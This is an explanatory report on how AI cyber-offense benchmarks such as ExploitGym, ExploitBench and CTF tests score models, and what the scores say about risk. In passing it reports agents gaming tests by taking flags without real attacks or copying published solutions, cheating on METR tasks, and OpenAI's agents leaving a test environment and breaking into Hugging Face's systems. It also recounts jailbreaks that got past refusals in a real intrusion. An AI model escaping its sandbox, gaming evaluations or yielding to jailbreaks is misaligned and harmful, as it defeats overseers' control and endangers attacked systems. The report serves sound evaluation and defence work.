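The secrecy is justified, but it prevents readers from judging how serious or original the findings are. "A zero-day in a database" can describe a flaw in a rarely used feature or one that affects every user. The developers who receive the reports can judge the findings, and they don't depend on Irregular or OpenAI for work. Once they have released fixes, Irregular could name the flaws and let other researchers check them. It would then have to replace the corresponding challenges, which would no longer test discovery.

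## Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, 83% on CyberGym and 17.5% on ExploitGym. Much of the difference comes from the tasks themselves, since making a program crash is easier than making it run an attacker's code. But scores also depend on choices that have little to do with how hard the attack is, and the table gives an example of each.

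| Choice | Example | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Mythos Preview on ExploitGym | 17.5% of all 898 tasks | About 27% of the tasks that are probably exploitable |
| Budget | Average model calls per ExploitGym task, under the same two-hour limit | 54 for Claude Opus 4.7 | 444 for GPT-5.4 |
| Set-up | GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym | 13.4% in the original experiment | 25.95% in OpenAI's |
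| Concentration | Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox 147 | 72.4% of attempts succeeded | Almost all the successes used the same two bugs |
| Route to success | Flags that six models captured in 240 CTF challenges | 1,056 flags | 770 flags backed by a demonstrated attack |
| Refusals | GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym | 120 successes with OpenAI's safety filters off | None with the filters on |

### How many tasks are possible

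Some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit. In private correspondence with Epoch AI, Wang and colleagues estimated that 60–70% of the tasks allow code execution when the mitigations are off. At the midpoint of that estimate, about 584 tasks allow it, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of those (25–29% across the full range).

This correction doesn't change the ranking within ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 rises from 13.4% to about 21%, and Mythos Preview still has 31% more successes. The correction matters more for judging how much room is left. If the ceiling is 65%, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% is about two thirds of the highest possible score, even though more than half the benchmark is unsolved. On CVE-Bench, every task has a reference exploit, so an agent that scored 42.4% would still have 57.6% of the tasks left that are known to be solvable.

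The 65% figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has published a list of which tasks are possible. The highest achievable score is presumably lower with the mitigations on.

Denominators also change when testers leave tasks out. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes a version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks instead of 898. MopMonk AI probably used the same version, since its 211 successes are 24.3% of 869. That difference is small, but OpenAI left out six of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, which could matter more. An agent that solves 17 of the remaining 34 scores 50%. On the full benchmark, it would score 42.5% if it failed all six missing tasks and 57.5% if it solved them all.

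### Turns, hours and dollars

Wang and colleagues gave every agent two hours per ExploitGym task, but the agent running GPT-5.4 made an average of 444 model calls per task, while the one running Claude Opus 4.7 made 54. The difference is mostly because Opus 4.7 tended to stop early.

The agents also worked at different speeds. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.4 calls per minute, enough for about 645 calls in two hours, while GLM-5.1 averaged 2.1, enough for about 250. A time limit therefore favours faster models, whether the speed comes from the model itself or from the company's servers.

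Applying ExploitBench's 300-turn limit to ExploitGym would have affected different agents. A call is roughly one turn, and both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged more than 300 calls per ExploitGym task. Their successful runs were shorter, averaging 220 and 257 calls, so the limit would have prevented some of their successes, but probably not most.

A limit in dollars would have changed the results again, because GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, compared with $3.40 for Opus 4.7. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* allowed only $3 per attempt, which is reasonable for CTF puzzles. In ExploitGym, even the cheapest model's successful runs averaged $3.75, so few of its successes would have fit within that limit.

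No single correction can convert scores from one time limit to another, because some models gain much more from extra time than others. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that Mythos Preview went from 127 ExploitGym successes to 204 when the limit rose from two hours to six, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 15. The paper's main results give 157 instead of 127, and the lower figure may come from a separate run or be a mistake. The extra four hours raised Mythos Preview's total by 61% if the starting figure is 127, or by 30% if it is 157.

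OpenAI's July system card avoids part of the problem by plotting ExploitGym success against output tokens, the units of text that a model writes. This shows whether one model beats another with the same number of tokens or only by using more. OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. Tokens are still an imperfect unit, because companies divide text into them differently and charge different prices for them.

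### Two scores for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% on ExploitGym in May 2026 and 25.95% in OpenAI's June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026). OpenAI did not state the time limit, scaffold or number of tasks behind its figure, but the published numbers rule out some possible causes of the difference.

The smaller set of tasks is probably not one of them, because in a single run 25.95% corresponds to 233 successes out of 898, and no whole number of successes out of 869 gives that percentage.

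A longer time limit could explain the whole gap. In the original experiment, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks, or about 323. To reach 233 successes, it would have needed to succeed on 113 of those, or about 35%. Mythos Preview ran out of time on about 216 tasks, and by Berkeley RDI's figures it gained 77 successes from four more hours, or 36% of its unfinished tasks. If it actually had 157 successes before the extra time, it gained only 47. At that lower rate, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded on about 21% of all tasks, so extra time would explain only part of the gap.

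A different scoring rule could also explain the gap. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the original experiment, or 23.4% of the tasks, before the judge rejected 90 of them because the agent had exploited the wrong flaw. If OpenAI's June figure counted every flag, most of the gap would disappear. This explanation is less likely, because OpenAI's system card from two weeks later describes the same judging step as the paper. Different instructions or reasoning settings may also have contributed.

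Whatever the cause, GPT-5.5's two scores differ by 12.6 percentage points, about three times the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the original experiment. Someone who compared OpenAI's 25.95% for GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview's 17.5% would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 did better under the same conditions.

In August, OpenAI said it had run ExploitGym on a "new internal implementation", which may explain why its published scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber are inconsistent.

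Set-up also affects ExploitBench scores, but more for some models than others. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 with reminders to keep working and 9.55 without them, a drop of 3.5%. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 with reminders and 4.30 when it worked without them in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, a drop of 22%.

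For FrontierCyber, Irregular reports each model's success rate with its best scaffold. This makes it less likely that a poor scaffold hides a model's ability, but it also favours models that Irregular has tried in more scaffolds, because the best of five results tends to be higher than the best of two.

### A high score from two bugs

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test on the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Anthropic gave the agent five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model had found, for a total of 250 attempts. The test left out the sandbox that normally confines web content in Firefox. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of attempts.

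Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, so this figure is not the share of Firefox bugs that the model could exploit. For that reason, Anthropic also examined what happened without those two bugs. In all, Mythos Preview could use four different bugs to run code, while Claude Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

The 72.4% shows that Mythos Preview could usually pick out a highly exploitable bug from a large set and turn it into a working attack, and an attacker needs only one such bug. The count of four better measures how widely the skill applies, and it suggests that the model would have done much worse without the two easiest bugs. Under ExploitGym's rules, an agent that switched to an easier bug would have failed the task.

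A score is also less certain than the number of attempts suggests when most successes come from a few bugs. If the 250 attempts were independent, a result of 72.4% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. But this result depends mostly on two bugs, and another version of Firefox might have had no bugs that easy to exploit, or five of them. More attempts at the same bugs would not reduce that uncertainty. Testers can show how concentrated the successes are by reporting the number of different bugs exploited alongside the success rate.

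### How agents get their flags

A correct flag is supposed to prove that an agent carried out an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, checks this for 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 CTF challenges. The challenges come from Cybench, Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF and CTFTiny.

The study reconstructs each attempt from its record to find the first step that exploited the target and the first place the flag appeared. An attempt counts as genuine if the target revealed the flag after a real attack. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, assessed each attempt separately, and the main results use the Anthropic model's verdicts. People reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

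| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through a demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| From the target, without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| From memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| By a guess, a leak or an unclear route | 3 | 0.3% |

The second row arguably counts as success, at least in part, because an agent can sometimes solve a cryptography puzzle by calculation alone, without doing anything to a target. Including those flags raises the share of legitimate solutions to 83.8%, leaving 16.2% that are harder to defend as legitimate.

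Most of these unsupported flags came from badly protected challenges rather than from cheating or memory. For example, an agent might find the flag in a file it was allowed to read. In a less common case, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target in a Cybench task, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag from there. The ordinary check counted this as a success.

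When the study counted only demonstrated attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. These appear to be percentage points, because the totals imply a fall from about 74% of attempts to 54%. The models' ranking also changed. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on Hack The Box. With only six models, some of them close together, small changes in score can reorder them, so the Hack The Box correlation does not show that its scores are meaningless.

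The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. On CTFTiny, 8.6% of the flags were unsupported, compared with 31.0% on Cybench. Reducing every CTF score by a fifth would therefore not make the scores comparable. There is also no quick way to find the unsupported successes. A simple detector that looked for suspicious commands marked 29% of them, but also 28% of the genuine ones.

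Security researchers rechecked 92 of the verdicts and agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" labels and 86.7% of the labels for flags without a demonstrated attack. Those rates are high enough to support the overall finding, but some individual runs may be mislabeled.

How testers treat shortcuts can matter even more in other kinds of tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. R&D World reports three estimates from the same runs:

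| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. These were not attacks on software, but when a cyber benchmark gives only one number, that number may depend on the same kind of decision.

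### Refusals and early stopping

An agent that refuses a task usually scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Leaving out the refused tasks would raise GPT-5.4's score only from 6.0% to 6.3%, so refusals do not explain the gap between its score and the highest scores.

The companies' external safety filters have a far larger effect. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, the agent averaged 4.4 requests and made no progress towards an exploit. The same model can therefore score 13.4% with the filters off and zero with them on. The first score measures the model's ability, and the second measures what an ordinary user can do with it. Both are worth measuring, but a table that mixes them cannot be used to compare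 models on either.

A model that refuses fewer requests can still score lower on a test of skill. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0%, even with the reduced safeguards that approved defenders get. Yet Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench under the usual limit of 300 turns.

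OpenAI describes the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as both more permissive and more capable than GPT-5.5, so its higher ExploitGym score (39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5) could reflect either change. OpenAI could help separate the two by publishing the number of refusals with each score.

Early stopping is harder to interpret than a refusal, because it can be the right decision. If 30–40% of ExploitGym's flaws cannot be exploited, an agent should stop once it correctly concludes that it is working on one of them, but ExploitGym gives it no credit for doing so. Opus 4.7 clearly stopped too often, since other models exploited many flaws that it did not, but the benchmark cannot show how many of its decisions to stop were correct. ExploitGym also does not penalize an agent that keeps trying an impossible task for two hours.

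### When an agent leaves the test

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, during an evaluation on ExploitGym, its models left the test environment and looked for the benchmark's solutions on another company's systems.

This contamination happens during the test, so removing old tasks from a model's training data does not prevent it. ExploitGym's flags are new each time, so an agent cannot copy the flag, but it could copy an exploit and use that to obtain the flag. The judge can reject a copied exploit only if it has a complete record of where the agent went and what it found.

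Tests of offensive ability are especially vulnerable to agents looking for the answers. An isolated environment protects the answers only if the agent cannot break out, and breaking out is close to the skill that these benchmarks measure. A set-up that worked for the models of 2025 may therefore give invalid scores for stronger ones. The score could be too high because the agent found the answer, or too low because it spent its time looking for the answer instead of working on the task.

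To trust a high score, a reader now needs evidence of what the agent could connect to, who monitored it, and whether anyone checked the successful runs for outside help. OpenAI says its August ExploitGym tests used hardened, isolated environments with strict monitoring. That is a sensible response, but outsiders must rely on the company's account unless an independent group repeats the test.

### Combining 15 tests into one index

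Epoch AI tried to get around the lack of a common scale by merging about 15 tests into a single cyber index, which it published in June 2026. The tests include Cybench, CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's cyber ranges.

A simple average would not work, because each model has taken a different selection of tests and would gain from having taken the easy ones. Epoch AI instead adapted its general capabilities index, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. In the general method, a model's expected score is

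1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose *a* is 1 for two tests. Model A scores 50% on the first, and Model B scores 88%, which puts B two units ahead of A. B scores 50% on the second test, so that test must be two units harder than the first. The method therefore predicts that A would score about 12% on the second test, although A never took it. If the models have enough tests in common, the same reasoning puts all of them on one scale.

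Before fitting the index, Epoch AI adjusts scores for each test's ceiling, for example by dividing ExploitGym scores by 0.65. The results barely change for any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more. This is partly because a lower ceiling raises every model's adjusted score, and the method offsets most of that increase by estimating a lower difficulty for ExploitGym.

The index has two advantages. Old tests can still separate weak models while new ones separate strong models, so the scale does not end when one benchmark saturates. The index also keeps some incompatible results apart. For example, OpenAI changed the set-up of its CTF test between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI treats the two versions as different tests.

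On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index also helped settle a dispute about whether the two models were equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger.

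Epoch AI's index cannot correct errors in the scores that go into it. Epoch AI read some of the scores off published charts, and it could not confirm the details of a private test by the security company XBOW. The scoring rules also differ. Most scores are for a single attempt, but Anthropic's test on smart contracts counts a success in any of eight attempts, and OpenAI's cyber ranges count one in any of 16. The index can treat a test with a generous rule as an easier test if the same rule applies to every model, but it cannot correct for a company that gives its own model a better scaffold or more time.

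A single capability index also hides differences in what models are good at. For example, GPT-5.5 had more kernel successes than Mythos Preview in ExploitGym but far fewer successes overall. The tests in the index range from writing simple commands to taking over a network. Most measure exploitation, but one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, measures defence. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it does not use the index to judge how much Mythos Preview improved at finding them.

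Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index came from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and the smart-contract test. The estimate for the strongest models therefore depends on far fewer than 15 tests, and adding or removing one of those four could change it noticeably.

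## What the scores say about risk

A benchmark score measures what an agent can do in a test. Whether that skill leads to harm also depends on who defends the target, who can use the model, whether an attack is worth the attacker's time and money, and how quickly defenders react. Benchmarks provide most of the evidence on the agent's skill but much less on these other factors.

| Link between score and harm | What benchmarks contribute | Other evidence |
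|---|---|---|
| Capability in a test | Nearly all of the evidence | Experts' reading of the runs |
| Capability against defended targets | Some, if the test includes mitigations or automatic defences | Attacks on current products and live networks |
| Access to the model | Little, unless testers repeat the test with safeguards on | Attempts to get around safeguards; the release of downloadable weights |
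| Attackers' interest and resources | The cost of an attempt | Investigations of real intrusions |
| Defenders' response | Almost nothing | Records of flaws found, fixed and exploited |

However well a model scores, it adds nothing to what criminals can do if they have no access to it. Such a model can still be dangerous if it does damage on its own as an agent, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

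### Targets that people defend

Scores can understate what an attacker could achieve because testers limit how many tokens a model can use. Lyptus Research measures a model's cyber skill by how long a human would need for the tasks it can handle. The Decoder reports that Lyptus's estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the limit was raised from two million tokens to ten million. An attacker with a valuable target could use far more tokens.

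Attackers can also try many targets, while most benchmarks count one attempt at each task. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking into any one system has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^100). In practice the attempts are not independent, because many organisations run the same software, so a single exploit may work on hundreds of systems or fail on all of them. Even so, a score of 5% is not reassuring if the attacker will accept any victim.

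Scores can also overstate the danger. ExploitGym gives the agent a flaw and an input that triggers it, which an attacker would normally have to find. AISI's ranges have no human defenders, and the agents in AgentCyberRange set off many alarms. Skill at avoiding detection doesn't necessarily improve along with skill at exploitation. Irregular found that, on 22 short challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

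Which error matters more depends on the target. The tests leave out defenders, which distorts the result for a bank whose staff watch its network around the clock, but hardly does so for a small firm that would not notice an intruder for weeks. Likewise, giving the agent a description of the flaw makes a test of zero-days unrealistic, but an attacker can look up the description of a publicly known flaw.

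*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) describes a test in which ten professionals and several agents looked for flaws in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own multi-agent scaffold, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Existing scaffolds, including Codex, did worse than most of the humans. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with software that requires a graphical interface, but some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

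The study is good evidence that agents' skill extends beyond puzzles and rebuilt software, and the models it used are now a year old. Because the test was authorised, it does not show whether ARTEMIS could have stayed on the network while defenders tried to remove it.

### How scores enter companies' decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its set of rules for deciding what protection a model needs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and a model that meets either one qualifies:

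- it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, had reached this level. It therefore paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and introduced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring that can interrupt risky actions. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with limits on its cyber abilities.

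OpenAI cited as evidence Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, Astra's results on newer V8 bugs, and tests by OpenAI's experts on a browser and an operating system. The ExploitBench score could not have met either condition, because the bugs were already known and the target was one component of a browser. The experts' tests come much closer to meeting the first condition. Astra's browser attack ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and its operating system attack gave an ordinary user's account full control.

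Even so, the first condition requires success on "many" systems, and the experts' tests covered only one browser and one operating system. The experts had also intervened to have Astra adapt the browser attack to the official release. FrontierCyber has many more targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. OpenAI therefore had to extrapolate from a few deep tests and a broad but easier one. Doing so is defensible for a safety threshold because wrongly rating a model "High" could leave a dangerous model poorly protected, which is worse than the delay and inconvenience caused by a wrong "Critical" rating.

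AISI's Zero Energy results later gave independent support, mainly for the second condition. Constantin reports that AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the Critical level. The agents received a general goal and found their own route through a hardened network, although no human was defending it.

The rating also means that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards when the company uses Astra internally. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of the model and monitors all work in which the model uses tools. It does this because keeping a model away from the public reduces the risk of people misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

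Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before a suitable public benchmark of exploitation existed. It gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which gave them a head start on attackers.

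Anthropic could use tests to compare its next model with earlier ones. Epoch AI quotes the system card for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as placing the model far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Comparisons like this are the best use of benchmarks, because they can show whether a new model is much more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, as long as neither scores near the maximum. Benchmarks are less useful for deciding how dangerous the earlier model was, which is why both companies also rely on experts and on attacks on real software.

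Scores can influence developers of open-weight models too, but those developers have fewer options. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

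### Safeguards off and on

Most of the scores that companies and governments use come from models tested with their safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide a model's skill. That skill matters even if the public version refuses such work, because approved security professionals get versions with fewer restrictions, developers use models internally, and attackers may find ways around the safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped them.

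The most direct comparison of the two conditions is the filtered run of GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. OpenAI's default filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before any action, and the model's successes fell from 120 without the filters to zero with them. The filters removed essentially all of the measured ability for someone who openly asks for an exploit.

ExploitGym doesn't test jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. A determined attacker would try them. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes an intruder who used Claude Code and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. Claude Code at first refused to help explore the targets, but forty minutes later the intruder had got around the refusal and was carrying out a live attack.

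Newer models resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse could still help a patient attacker, but OpenAI has other protections, including separate classifiers that check for misuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk. An attacker has to get past all of them repeatedly during an attack that may take hours.

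A safeguards-off score shows what would happen if the safeguards failed, while a safeguards-on score shows how well they work against whatever the testers tried, so neither can replace the other.

### Models that anyone can download

These protections depend on the developer's control of the computers that run the model. OpenAI can place a filter between the user and GPT-5.5, record what the user does, close the account, or withdraw the model. Attackers can run a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can do none of this. Training the model to refuse leaves some protection in the weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

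In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI has no such commercial interest and had a similar experience with other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got it to comply by asking again a few times.

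The risk from an open-weight model therefore depends more directly on its capability. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. The table combines results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* with more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder.

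| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench bugs with code execution (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes show 95% confidence intervals as error bars. They also combine each model's results into an overall capability score. A 400-point lead in this score multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score has a wider interval than the other models' scores because it comes only from ExploitBench, while theirs draw on more tasks in more areas.

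If the 41 bugs are treated as independent trials, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. That is far below the leading models' 49%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in exploit development. One takeover in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often Kimi K3 could take over a weakly defended network. The one success does show that the model can do it, and someone with the weights can keep trying.

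### How long the lead lasts

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The estimate, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, presents, uses Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

| Model | Month of release (2026) | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
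| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 171 |

GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model at the time of the October estimate, scores between the best closed models released in March and April. That put it six to seven months behind in October. Because GLM-5.3 came out in August, its developer took four to five months to catch up with those closed models. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

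AISI measures the gap by comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well. In July it put the gap at four months on 70 short tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and at just under seven months on The Last Ones, a range where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months falls between AISI's two July figures.

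An open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its weights came out in November, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences are too small to rank the two models. Neither model solved Zero Energy. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it.

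When open models trail closed ones by a stable interval, closed models' scores help forecast what open models will be able to do. If open developers take four to seven months to match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an equally capable model will be available for download between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. The January-to-April forecast could be too early or too late, because the past lag of a few months may not hold for the latest jumps in capability.

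### Attackers' motives and means

Computing costs are now a small obstacle. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of Zero Energy cost about $50. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones, successful or not, costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which does much worse.

Attackers also may not need exploits, because an easier method is often available. CSIS cites figures showing that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and that weaknesses in how organisations check people's identities played a part in almost 90% of the cases one security company investigated. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need an agent that can defeat V8's sandbox. ExploitGym and ExploitBench therefore cover a severe kind of attack but not the most common one.

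CSIS argues that AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper rather than creating new ones. Attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, and most used existing methods. According to CSIS, mid-level groups benefit most, such as ransomware gangs with some technical skill but limited staff. They can tell when a model's output is wrong, which beginners often cannot, and they have more to gain from extra speed than the best-equipped governments. In the Mexican case, one skilled person directed every stage of the attack.

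The CSIS account fairly describes the attacks known in spring 2026, but part of it is out of date. CSIS saw a wide gap between what AI could do in a laboratory and what attackers used, and pointed out that Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. Since November, anyone has been able to download a model that matches Mythos Preview's successor on AISI's new ranges. Agents that complete whole attacks on their own also reduce the need for the human expertise that CSIS considers essential. Its point about motives still holds, because a criminal with a cheap exploit must still decide which company to attack and how to make money from it.

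### What defenders have seen

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do, and their results offer some evidence of how models perform outside tests. One example is curl, the file-transfer program. Researchers have audited its code heavily, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools.

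Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advance was in exploiting them. Another explanation is that curl had few flaws left for any tool to find. One project can't settle which is right, but in either case a high exploitation score did not mean finding many new flaws in well-maintained code. Curl's maintainers also noted how few false alarms there were, and Epoch AI suggests that this is partly because the model can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

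At 21 notable organisations, serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, after Project Glasswing began. The increase does not show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

According to figures from the security firm VulnCheck, reported by Clubic in November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds had been recorded that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the rise. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, which is evidence that better AI tools have not yet made most new flaws dangerous. But because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The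 share could also rise later, since attackers may not yet have used some of the newest flaws, and defenders do not detect every attack.

Finding more flaws helps only if fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. A published fix can lead attackers to a flaw before users receive the update, as GPT-5.6 Sol's attack on a runtime in FrontierCyber showed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A user who merely loaded a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords.

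ExploitBench gives the agent a known bug and its fix, which is close to what an attacker has in the days or weeks between a fix's publication and its delivery to users. A high score therefore does correspond to a real danger during that period. Mozilla and other developers can reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which would protect users even from a model that scores 100%.
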